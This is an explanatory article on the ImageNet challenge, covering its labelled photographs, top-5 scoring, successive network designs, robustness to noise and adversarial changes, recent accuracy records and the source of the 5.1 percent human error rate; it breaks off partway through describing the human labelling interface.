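# ImageNet classifiers: how they passed the human error rate, and how they fare under image noise

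## What did the ImageNet challenge ask of a classifier, and how was it scored?

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. In its best-known task, image classification, a program had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 classes such as "strawberry", "school bus" and "miniature schnauzer". Between 2010 and 2015 the best error rate fell from 28.2 percent to 3.57 percent (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). That was below the 5.1 percent error rate of one trained person who had labelled a sample of the same test images. Researchers then found that classifiers with excellent scores lost much of their accuracy when noise, blur or fog was added to the photographs. Both findings depend on where the pictures came from, who labelled them, and what counted as a mistake.

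### The photographs and their labels

The contest grew out of ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. Its categories come from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy by meaning, so that "whippet" sits below "dog". By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to the organisers' account of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The classification task used 1,000 of these categories. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20, including a single "dog" category. In 2012 the ImageNet organisers replaced 90 of their categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, and the list has stayed the same since. They count 120 breeds on it, though the textbook chapter *Datasets* gives 118.

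To find pictures of a class, the organisers typed its names into image search engines. They also searched with the parent word added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each picture therefore had its label before anyone looked at it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then received batches of candidate images with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, and selected every image that contained the object, however cluttered the scene. Several people voted on each picture. Because people agree on "cat" faster than on "Burmese cat", the organisers set the number of votes separately for each class, after at least ten workers had voted on a first sample. According to *Datasets*, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet over the years.

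When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, which makes the labels 99.7 percent precise. That is a good result, but it measures only whether each picture contains the thing on its label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that the workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were, so someone confirming one breed of terrier did not know that the list held two dozen. The workers also did not record what else was in the picture. When Tsipras and colleagues had people re-examine 10,000 images, they found objects from two or more classes in over a fifth of them. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, put the share at 15 to 21 percent.

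From 2012 on, the classification data came in three parts:

| Part | Images | Per class | What the teams received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | images and labels |
| Validation set | 50,000 | 50 | images and labels |
| Test set | 100,000 | 100 | images only |

Teams trained their classifiers on the training set, checked them on the validation set during development, and sent their answers for the test set to a server, which returned no results until the contest closed. The organisers still have not released the test labels, so for years researchers outside the contest have usually reported results on the validation set, while also using scores on the same 50,000 images to choose designs and settings. The "ImageNet error" in a later paper may therefore be measured on different images from those used for a contest result.

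### One listed label, five guesses

Each image *i* has a single listed label, $C_i$. A classifier may return up to five labels for it, $c_{i1}$ to $c_{i5}$, with the most confident first. Let $d_{ij}$ be 0 if guess *j* matches the listed label and 1 if it does not. Over *N* images,

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d_{ij}.$$

The minimum is 0 if any of the five guesses matches, so top-5 error is the share of images on which all five are wrong. Top-1 error is the share on which the first guess is wrong. Random guessing would give 99.9 percent top-1 error and 99.5 percent top-5 error.

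The organisers allowed five guesses because they had paid for only one label per picture. Marking every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "strawberry" that shows a strawberry and an apple. A program cannot tell which of the two the label names, so with a single guess its score on such a picture would depend on chance.

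For example, a photograph might show a desk with a laptop, a coffee mug and a keyboard on it, and have "desk" as its listed label. Three imaginary classifiers answer as follows.

| Classifier | Five guesses, most confident first | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | laptop, notebook computer, computer keyboard, desk, coffee mug | wrong | right |
| B | laptop, notebook computer, computer keyboard, mouse, monitor | wrong | wrong |
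| C | desk, tiger, canoe, strawberry, school bus | right | right |

A describes the scene very well but fails the top-1 test. B fails both the top-1 and top-5 tests, although its first three guesses all fit things on the desk. It used two of its five guesses on "laptop" and "notebook", which are separate ImageNet classes for what most people regard as one object. C passes both tests even though four of its five answers are absurd. Under multi-label accuracy, a later measure, a first guess is correct if it matches any label reviewers judged correct, so "laptop" would count for both A and B. Freiesleben and Zezulka make the same complaint, using a schnauzer as their example.

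Pictures like this one are fairly common in the real set. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reproduces an ImageNet photograph labelled "desk" that also shows a screen, a monitor and a coffee mug. Kisel and colleagues found one labelled "mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other classes. With twelve classes in the picture, a program that recognised them all but had no hint which one was the label would include it among its five guesses about 42 percent of the time.

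Allowing five guesses therefore fixes most, though not all, of the problems caused by single labels, but it also makes the test easier on pictures with only one object, as Tsipras and colleagues note. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the best network tested had a top-1 error of about 17 percent on the validation set and a top-5 error of about 4 percent. In the first years the organisers also computed top-1 error and a third measure, which penalised mistaking one dog breed for another less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used top-5 alone. The contest's famous percentages are therefore top-5 errors, while most of the noise tests use top-1, so it makes no sense to subtract one from the other.

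### How a convolutional network arrives at its guesses

The classifier that won in 2012, now known as AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, or weights. The organisers describe that year as a turning point for the field.

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights a few pixels across. The program lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight above it, records the sum of the products, and moves on to the next patch. For example, applying the one-dimensional filter (−1, 0, 1) to a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 200, 200 gives 0, 190, 190. The result is zero where the brightness is constant and large where dark meets bright, so running such a filter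 over a whole image produces a map of edges.

One layer of the network contains dozens or hundreds of filters, and so produces as many maps. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, usually after the network has set all negative values to zero, and a deep network repeats this many times. Filters in early layers mostly respond to edges and patches of colour. Further up they respond to textures and parts of objects, such as fur or wheels. The last layer turns all this into 1,000 scores $z_1$ to $z_{1000}$, one per class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

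$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

The five classes with the highest probabilities are the five guesses.

The network's weights start as random numbers, so its first guesses are worthless. For each small batch of training images, the program computes a loss, typically $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the listed label. The loss is large when $p$ is low. The program then uses gradient descent to reduce the loss. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight *w* and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training runs through the 1.2 million images many times.

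Training a classifier can reinforce any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would use it. Tsipras and colleagues found evidence of this in pictures with several objects. In 650 of 2,156 such pictures, most people chose something other than the listed label as the main object, yet classifiers predicted the listed label far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, people chose "military uniform" where the networks predicted the listed label, "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet. The networks had presumably learned which of the two labels ImageNet tends to attach to such pictures, which helps on the validation set and perhaps nowhere else.

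Contest teams often trained several networks, with different random starts or designs, and averaged their probabilities. Such a group, called an ensemble, usually has a lower error than its members because the mistakes they do not share partly cancel. It takes several times as much computing to run as a single network.

### Four ways to test the finished classifier

An error rate measured on one set of photographs is of interest mainly as an estimate of the error on other photographs, and it matters a good deal which others. The usual assumption is that they are of the same kind. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ for the population of labelled images from which the training examples came. In the notation of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, clean accuracy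 is the probability of a correct answer on a fresh draw from that population:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x)=y\big).$$

Recht and colleagues calculate that, with 10,000 test images, chance shifts the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point either way (at 95 percent confidence). The assumption that the images are all of the same kind is less secure. The organisers gathered the validation and test images up to three years after the training images, and Kisel and colleagues found signs of this delay in the images. In the training set, "canoe" mostly shows canoes, but in the validation set it shows only kayaks. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show one building in Buenos Aires.

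A harder test uses newly collected images. The population changes from $\mathcal{D}$ to some other $\mathcal{D}'$, which is called distribution shift. The shift can be obvious, as in training on sunny streets and testing in the rain, or almost impossible to see. Recht and colleagues produced a shift of the second kind when they built ImageNetV2, a new set of 10,000 images. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using Flickr pictures uploaded in a similar period and Mechanical Turk workers to check them. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of classifiers, and AlexNet went from 56.5 percent to 44.0. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, so the old scores were still useful for choosing between them, even though they overstated accuracy on the new images.

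The third test keeps the old photographs and degrades them. A corruption is a change such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, which the tester applies without regard to the classifier. Gaussian noise, for instance, adds to every pixel value a random number from a bell curve, much as a camera sensor does in poor light. Because the object and the label stay the same, the tester can put any loss of accuracy down to the damage, at least as long as a person can still recognise the object. For a set *C* of corruptions *c*, each weighted by how often it occurs, Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average

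$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

Their ImageNet-C, a set of validation images under 15 corruptions, became a common way to estimate it.

An adversarial example is also an altered photograph, but here the alteration is small and someone has computed it to make one particular classifier fail. The method is close to training in reverse: hold the weights still, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, allowed changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel value in one of their tests, which is two steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. With $\delta$ for the change and *b* for the budget that limits its size, the accuracy in question is the worst case:

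$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Taken literally, this formula uses the same $\delta$ for every image. In practice an attacker computes a new $\delta$ for each image, so the minimum belongs inside the probability. An image then counts as correct only if no change within the budget makes the classifier misclassify it.

Suppose a classifier names 80 of 100 photographs correctly, but only 50 after a tester adds noise and 70 after the tester adds fog. Its clean accuracy is 80 percent, and its average accuracy over the two corruptions is 60 percent. Its worst-case accuracy, when an attacker chooses a tiny change to fool it, could still be close to zero, because random noise almost never matches the pattern an attacker would choose.

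Researchers often use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Taori and colleagues also count corruptions and adversarial examples as distribution shifts. They call these shifts "synthetic" and use "natural" for the shift to unmodified photographs from a new source. Hendrycks and Dietterich complain that many papers use "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness.

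## How did the error rate fall from 28 percent to under 4 percent?

The winning top-5 error in the classification task fell every year of the contest. The table below excludes results from models also trained on outside images. The 2010 figure comes from Freiesleben and Zezulka, and the 2014 and 2015 figures come from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The organisers' chart in ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017) shows the whole series, rounded, from 28 percent down to 2.3 percent.

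| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error (%) | Share of the previous year's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2 | |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (runner-up 26.17) | 16.42 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (runner-up VGG, 7.32) | 6.66 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 16% |
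| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 | 25% |

AlexNet brought the largest fall in percentage points, but 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the errors that were left.

The first two rows come from a slightly different test. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011, dropping places such as "New Zealand beach" because nobody could draw a box around them, and replaced others with the dog breeds in 2012. Only 639 classes were on the list in all of the first five years. These changes explain very little of the drop in error. AlexNet's developers trained a version of their network on the 2010 images and got a top-5 error of 17.0 percent, against 28.2 percent for that year's winner. They could make this comparison because the organisers later released the test labels for 2010, the only year for which they did so.

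### AlexNet: a network large enough to need new methods

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 relied on features that people had designed. They described each patch of a photograph using a fixed rule, such as counting the edges that ran in each direction, and only the final step learned from labelled images. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto instead used gradient descent to set every weight in their network, from the first edge filters to the class scores. The network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

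Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by then. Training one with 60 million weights required fast computation and a way to keep the network from memorising its 1.2 million training images, a failure called overfitting.

Part of the speed came from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a filter's output $y$ with $\max(0, y)$. Many older networks used an S-shaped curve such as $1/(1+e^{-y})$, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Gradient descent multiplies the slopes of successive layers together to work out how to change the early weights, so eight such layers would multiply the correction by at most $(1/4)^8$, or about 1/65,000, ignoring the effect of the weights themselves. A ReLU has a slope of 1 wherever its input is positive. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) counts it among the keys to the success of deep networks, because it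 speeds up training and leads to better solutions.

The rest of the speed came from hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) can apply a filter at many positions in an image at once. The Toronto group divided the network between two gaming GPUs and trained it in under a week.

They used dropout and data augmentation to reduce overfitting. Data augmentation makes altered copies of the training images. The program cut a random square of 224 × 224 pixels from each 256 × 256 picture and flipped it left to right half the time. With 32 possible positions in each direction and two orientations, one photograph yields roughly 2,000 different inputs, all with the same label. The program also varied the colours a little. Because the same object appears in different positions during training, memorising exact pixel positions does less to reduce the network's training error.

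AlexNet uses dropout in its first two fully connected layers, switching off a random half of the units in each layer at every training step. A unit that helps only in combination with one particular other unit is then useless half the time, so training favours units that help in many combinations. At test time all the units are on, and the program halves their outputs to keep the totals the same as in training. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that dropout spread to other networks largely because of its ImageNet results.

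Published sources give AlexNet's error rate as either 16.4 or 15.3 percent. Birchfield (2026) lists 16.4 in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook he produced with an AI model. This is the average of five networks that the team trained on the contest's own data. For 15.3, the team added two networks that they had first trained on the entire ImageNet release of autumn 2011, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Freiesleben and Zezulka put AlexNet's lead over the runner-up at about 11 percentage points, which fits the 15.3 figure. With the contest data alone, the lead was just under 10 points.

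### VGG and GoogLeNet: more layers, built from cheaper parts

Clarifai, a company that Matthew Zeiler founded, won in 2013 with networks much like AlexNet. One improvement of that period was to move the first filters across the image in smaller steps, so that they skipped less detail. The two leading entries of 2014 were much deeper than AlexNet, which had eight layers with weights. VGG had up to 19, and GoogLeNet had 22.

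VGG, named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, uses almost exclusively filters of 3 × 3 pixels, the smallest size that has a centre and a neighbour on every side. A filter in a second such layer takes the outputs of the first as its input, so it covers 5 × 5 pixels of the original, and a filter in a third layer covers 7 × 7. If each layer takes in *C* maps and produces *C* maps, one layer of 7 × 7 filters has $49C^2$ weights, whereas three layers of 3 × 3 filters have $3 \times 9C^2 = 27C^2$. With 256 maps, that is 3.2 million weights for the single layer and 1.8 million for the three. The three layers also apply a ReLU three times instead of once, so they can represent more complicated patterns over the same area.

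GoogLeNet, built by a team at Google, uses several filter sizes because the same object can fill a photograph or occupy a corner of it. Its blocks, called Inception modules, each apply 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters to the same input in parallel, along with an operation that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. The module then stacks all the resulting maps so that the next layer can use whichever filter sizes were useful.

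In an early GoogLeNet module, applying 32 filters of 5 × 5 directly to the 192 input maps would take 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet first uses 1 × 1 filters, which mix the maps at each pixel separately, to combine the 192 maps into 16. This step takes 192 × 16 = 3,072 weights, and the 5 × 5 filters then need 25 × 16 × 32 = 12,800. The total is about a tenth of the original.

These reductions add up over the whole network, and GoogLeNet also lacks AlexNet's huge fully connected layers. *MAPS* (2026), a study that uses standard versions of many older networks, lists AlexNet with 61.1 million weights and 56.5 percent top-1 accuracy on the validation set, and GoogLeNet with 6.6 million weights and 69.8 percent. GoogLeNet is therefore more accurate with about one-ninth as many weights. VGG instead increased the amount of computation, and its 19-layer version needs 19.6 billion multiplications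 and additions for one image.

### Why deep networks would not start training

The VGG and GoogLeNet teams both needed special techniques to train their deep networks. He and colleagues report in their paper on rectifiers that the VGG team first trained a network with eight convolutional layers, then used its weights to initialize deeper ones. GoogLeNet had extra classifiers attached to its middle layers, which sent corrections directly there during training.

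The random starting weights caused the problem. If every layer multiplies the size of its signal by a factor $\beta$, then *L* layers multiply it by $\beta^L$. With many layers, the signal grows very large if $\beta$ is even slightly above 1 and shrinks toward zero if it is slightly below. Kaiming He and colleagues worked out which starting weights keep $\beta$ at 1.

Take one output value *y* of a layer. It is a sum over *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

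$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j.$$

For a filter of $k \times k$ pixels that reads *c* maps, $n = k^2c$, so a 3 × 3 filter on 64 maps has *n* = 576. The size of the signal is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, and independent of the inputs, the variances of the *n* products add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = n\,\mathrm{Var}[w]\;\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

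The inputs *x* are themselves outputs of the previous layer after a ReLU, so $x = \max(0, y_{\text{prev}})$. Before the ReLU, those values are spread evenly around zero. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero and leaves the positive half alone, which removes exactly half of the average square:

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[y_{\text{prev}}].$$

Putting the two together gives the change in variance from one layer to the next,

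$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\mathrm{Var}[w]\;\mathrm{Var}[y_{\text{prev}}].$$

The signal keeps its size if $\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\mathrm{Var}[w] = 1$, that is, if $\mathrm{Var}[w] = 2/n$. The program should therefore draw the starting weights from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{2/n}.$$

This rule is now called He initialisation. A similar calculation for the gradient in the backward pass replaces *n* with $k^2d$, where *d* is the number of filters in the layer. He and colleagues show that either condition is enough in ordinary networks.

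Before this, a common choice was a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer. He and colleagues calculate what that does to one of the VGG team's designs, which has ten convolutional layers of 3 × 3 filters. Their rule, in the version for gradients, asks for 0.059 in layers with 64 filters, 0.042 with 128, 0.029 with 256 and 0.021 with 512. A fixed 0.01 is too small by a factor of 5.9, 4.2, 2.9 or 2.1. Between the tenth layer and the second, these factors multiply to

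$$5.9 \times 4.2^2 \times 2.9^2 \times 2.1^4 \approx 17{,}000.$$

The gradient that reaches the second layer is about 17,000 times smaller than it should be, so the early filters hardly move.

An older rule by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio uses $\sqrt{1/n}$, because they derived it for layers without a ReLU. With ReLUs, it makes the signal too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per layer. Over 22 layers the factor grows to about 2,000, and the network still trained but started more slowly. Over 30 layers it is about 33,000, and training stalled completely, while a network with He initialisation learned. Both rules could train a 14-layer network, with almost identical errors (33.90 and 33.82 percent top-1). Good initialisation makes deep networks trainable, but there is no sign here that it makes them more accurate by itself.

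### A learned slope, and batch normalisation

The same paper introduced a small change to the ReLU. The parametric rectified linear unit, or PReLU, shrinks negative values by a factor *a* instead of setting them to zero:

$$f(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } y > 0,\\ a\,y & \text{if } y \le 0.\end{cases}$$

With *a* = 0 this is the ordinary ReLU. Earlier researchers had tried a fixed *a* = 0.01 and found it made almost no difference. Kaiming He and colleagues used gradient descent to learn *a* along with the weights, starting *a* at 0.25. On their 14-layer test network, top-1 error fell from 33.82 to 32.64 percent. A version with one *a* per layer did nearly as well, at 32.71 percent, and added only 13 adjustable numbers to the network.

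In the first layer, where the filters mostly detect edges, *a* was about 0.6 after training. This makes some sense, because a strong negative response there means an edge with dark and bright reversed, which is worth keeping when a layer has only 64 filters. Deeper layers mostly ended up with values closer to zero. An ensemble of larger networks with PReLUs reached 4.94 percent top-5 error on the contest's test set in early 2015, below the 5.1 percent human figure.

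He initialisation fixes the scale of the signal only at the start, and training then changes the weights. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google published a method at about the same time that corrects the scale at every step. In batch normalisation, the program takes the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of one map across the current batch of training images, computes their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and replaces each value with

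$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The fraction always has mean 0 and variance close to 1. Gradient descent adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ like any other weights, so the network can still learn a different scale if that lowers the loss. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the scaling factor above.

Batch normalization subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the square root of the variance. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a training step doubles the weights in the layer below, the values become 4, 8, 12 and 16, which normalize to the same four numbers. A change of scale in one layer therefore no longer disrupts the scale in all the layers above it. This allows training to take larger steps, and Ioffe and Szegedy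 matched the accuracy of an earlier Google network with one-fourteenth as many. Researchers still disagree about exactly why the method works so well.

Google's ensemble with batch normalisation reached an error rate of 4.82 percent. A finished classifier may have to label one image at a time, without a batch from which to compute the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It then uses averages of these values stored during training, which suit clean photographs but fit noisy ones badly.

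### Residual networks

Good starting weights and batch normalisation allowed very deep networks to learn, but they turned out to be worse than shallower ones. Kaiming He and the same three colleagues at Microsoft trained two "plain" networks, ordinary stacks of 18 and 34 layers, and the 34-layer network had the higher error on the validation set.

Overfitting doesn't explain the 34-layer network's higher error. An overfitted network does well on its training images, but the 34-layer network did worse than the 18-layer one on those too, throughout training. This is odd, because the deeper network must have a solution at least as good as the shallow one's. Copying the 18 trained layers into it and setting the other 16 to pass their input through unchanged would give the same answers as the shallow network. Gradient descent didn't find this solution or anything as good, even when the researchers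 trained a network for three times as long.

He and colleagues concluded that ordinary layers find it hard to learn to do nothing, and they changed the design so that doing nothing became easy. They grouped the layers in pairs and added a shortcut that carries the input of each pair around it:

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

Here *x* is the set of maps entering the block, and *F* is what the two layers compute from it. In simplified form, $F(x) = W_2\max(0, W_1x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the layers' weights, and another ReLU follows the addition. The layers now only have to learn the residual, which is the difference between the desired output and the input. If a block works best when it passes its input through unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero. The shortcut has no weights and requires one addition per value.

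The researchers could therefore compare plain and residual networks with the same depth and the same number of weights. These are their top-1 errors on the validation set:

| | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcut barely changes the final error, though the residual network learns faster at first. At 34 layers, the shortcut lowers the error by 3.5 points. Going from 18 to 34 layers makes the plain network slightly worse and the residual network clearly better.

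A standard explanation for this concerns the gradient. Treat *x* and *y* as single numbers, and leave aside the ReLU after the addition. The slope of a plain block is $F'(x)$, and the gradient at the bottom of a stack contains the product of all these slopes. The slope of a residual block is

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = F'(x) + 1.$$

The 34-layer network has 16 such blocks. If $F'$ were 0.1 in each, the plain product would be $0.1^{16}$, which is practically zero, and the residual product would be $1.1^{16}$, or about 4.6. The expanded residual product has one term that is exactly 1. This term comes from the path that takes every shortcut, along which the correction from the loss reaches the first block without passing through any weights.

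The mathematics is right but may not fully explain the result in the table. He and colleagues also used batch normalisation in their plain networks, and the gradients they measured there were of a healthy size. They therefore thought it unlikely that vanishing gradients had caused the problem, and guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly. They attribute the residual networks' better results to small corrections to an input being easier to learn than an entire new output. To support this, they measured how strongly the layers respond on a smaller data set, CIFAR-10. The responses were generally weaker in residual networks than in plain ones, and weaker still in deeper residual networks, so each layer seems to change the signal only a little.

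"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" used 1 × 1 filters, as GoogLeNet had, to limit the computing that deeper networks needed. A pair of 3 × 3 layers on 64 maps has about 74,000 weights. The paper's "bottleneck" block has about 70,000, although it takes in 256 maps. It reduces them to 64 with 1 × 1 filters, applies 3 × 3 filters, and expands the result back to 256 maps. The largest network for the contest had 152 layers and did not use dropout. It needed 11.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, fewer than VGG.

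### How much of the fall came from averaging?

The 3.57 percent that won in 2015 is not the error of a single network. The team averaged six residual networks of different depths, only two of which had 152 layers. Nearly all the leading results of those years came from ensembles, and He and colleagues list the top-5 errors with and without averaging:

| Design | Best single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
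| VGG, as entered in 2014 | 8.43% | 7.32% |
| GoogLeNet | 7.89% | 6.66% |
| PReLU network | 5.71% | 4.94% |
| Google network with batch normalisation | 5.81% | 4.82% |
| ResNet | 4.49% | 3.57% |

Averaging the predictions of several networks lowered the error by about one percentage point each time. Because every team did it, it explains little of the fall from 2014 to 2015, and the single residual network beat all the earlier ensembles. Comparisons between single networks and ensembles are a little rough because the single-network errors, except VGG's, come from the validation set, while the ensemble errors come from the test set.

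The error rate depends just as much on how a team presents the test images. When He and colleagues showed their 152-layer network, a ResNet, ten crops of each validation image and averaged its answers, its top-5 error was 5.71 percent. When they ran it over whole images at five different sizes, the error was 4.49 percent. Two error rates for the same ResNet can therefore differ by more than a percentage point.

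Adding layers did not always reduce error. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, a residual network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty and reached under 0.1 percent error on the training images. But its error on the test images was 7.93 percent, compared with 6.43 percent for a 110-layer network. The researchers attributed this to overfitting.

### The last two contests

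The 2016 winner, a Chinese team named Trimps-Soushen, entered another ensemble and had an error rate of 2.991 percent in ImageNet's official results. ResNeXt, a team that had divided each residual block into many parallel paths, came second with 3.031 percent, a difference of 40 images out of 100,000. ResNeXt's own entries differed by more than that. Its best ensemble scored 3.124 percent until the team used the validation set to tune how much each network counted in the average. Outside data did not help that year either. Trimps-Soushen got the same error rate with extra annotations, and another team, NUIST, did worse after adding photographs of places.

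In 2017 Jie Hu, Li Shen and Gang Sun, from the company Momenta and the University of Oxford, won with 2.25 percent. According to ImageNet, the runner-up had 2.48. Their addition, the squeeze-and-excitation block that gives SENet its name, deals with a limitation of convolution. A filter sees only a small patch and responds to it in the same way whatever the rest of the picture shows. The new block first reduces each map to one number, its average $z_c$ over the whole image. Two small fully connected layers turn the list of averages *z* into a list of multipliers *s* between 0 and 1,

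$$s = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(W_2\max(0, W_1 z)\big),$$

where the sigmoid is the S-shaped curve from the older networks. The block then multiplies every value in map *c* by $s_c$. If the averages suggest an animal with fur, for instance, the block can turn down maps that are useful mainly for telling vehicles apart. The extra layers handle one number per map instead of thousands, so they add very little computing, and designers can insert them into almost any network.

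By then, little error remained. The organisers announced the results on 17 July 2017 and held a workshop that month that marked the end of the contest (ImageNet, *beyond ilsvrc*, 2017). On 26 July they passed the three remaining challenges to Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions (ImageNet, 2017).

### The best accuracy today

Researchers have continued to use the contest's data, now usually under the name ImageNet-1k. The best single network of 2015, the 152-layer ResNet, had a top-1 accuracy of 80.6 percent on the validation set. The strongest figures in sources from 2026 are these:

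| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-5-L | 86.0% | ImageNet-1k only |
| EVT-L | 86.6% | ImageNet-1k |
| Xray-Visual | 89.3% | ViSE and MetaCLIP image collections; final layer on ImageNet-1k |
| CoCa | 91.0% | billions of labelled or captioned images, then ImageNet-1k |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% (on 48,114 images) | about 38 million public images, then ImageNet |

The first two are vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on every other, so even its first layer can combine information from opposite corners. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 percent accuracy for a model trained from scratch on the contest's images, compared with 85.5 percent for the best earlier convolutional network. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026) reports a slightly higher 86.6 percent for EVT-L. Both models take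 images of 384 × 384 pixels, while AlexNet and ResNet were trained on 224 × 224.

The other three models were trained on far more pictures. The figure in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) comes from a linear probe, in which the developers freeze the finished network and train only one new layer on ImageNet. They claim the record for that kind of test, and they got 89.1 percent with their own ViSE collection alone. CoCa, a 2022 Google model, ranks first among the 22 models in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), although the leaderboard does not mark the result as verified. Google trained CoCa on two enormous private collections, so nobody outside the company can repeat the work.

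The EVA-02 figure is the highest, but it leaves out some images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested the model against the original labels after excluding 1,886 validation images in which they found no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Codesota lists a large version of EVA-02 at 90.06 percent, so the exclusion may account for EVA-02's lead over CoCa. In the test by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 72.5 percent, so it was worse at predicting ImageNet's labels than a network built for that task.

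The highest documented accuracy is about 91 percent. Roughly six of the ten or so percentage points gained since 2015 came from networks trained only on the contest's training images. The rest came from networks trained on more data, but these were often much larger too, so the figures don't show how much of that gain came from the extra data and how much from size.

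## Where does the human error rate of 5.1 percent come from, and what passed it?

The human error rate of 5.1 percent comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford lab that organised the ImageNet contest. In August 2014, shortly after GoogLeNet won that year's contest, he wondered how a person would do on the same pictures, so he labelled 1,500 of the test images himself. Russakovsky and colleagues published the result in their account of the contest, where he appears as annotator A1. Karpathy also described the work in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014).

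A person can make errors on this test even though people supplied the labels, because the Mechanical Turk workers confirmed one class at a time, whereas Karpathy had to choose among all 1,000 classes.

### How a person took the test

Karpathy built a web page that showed one image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures from the training set for each class. The list followed the ImageNet hierarchy, so all the motor vehicles were grouped together, and the user could scroll through it or search it by name. The user answered by clicking on five classes.

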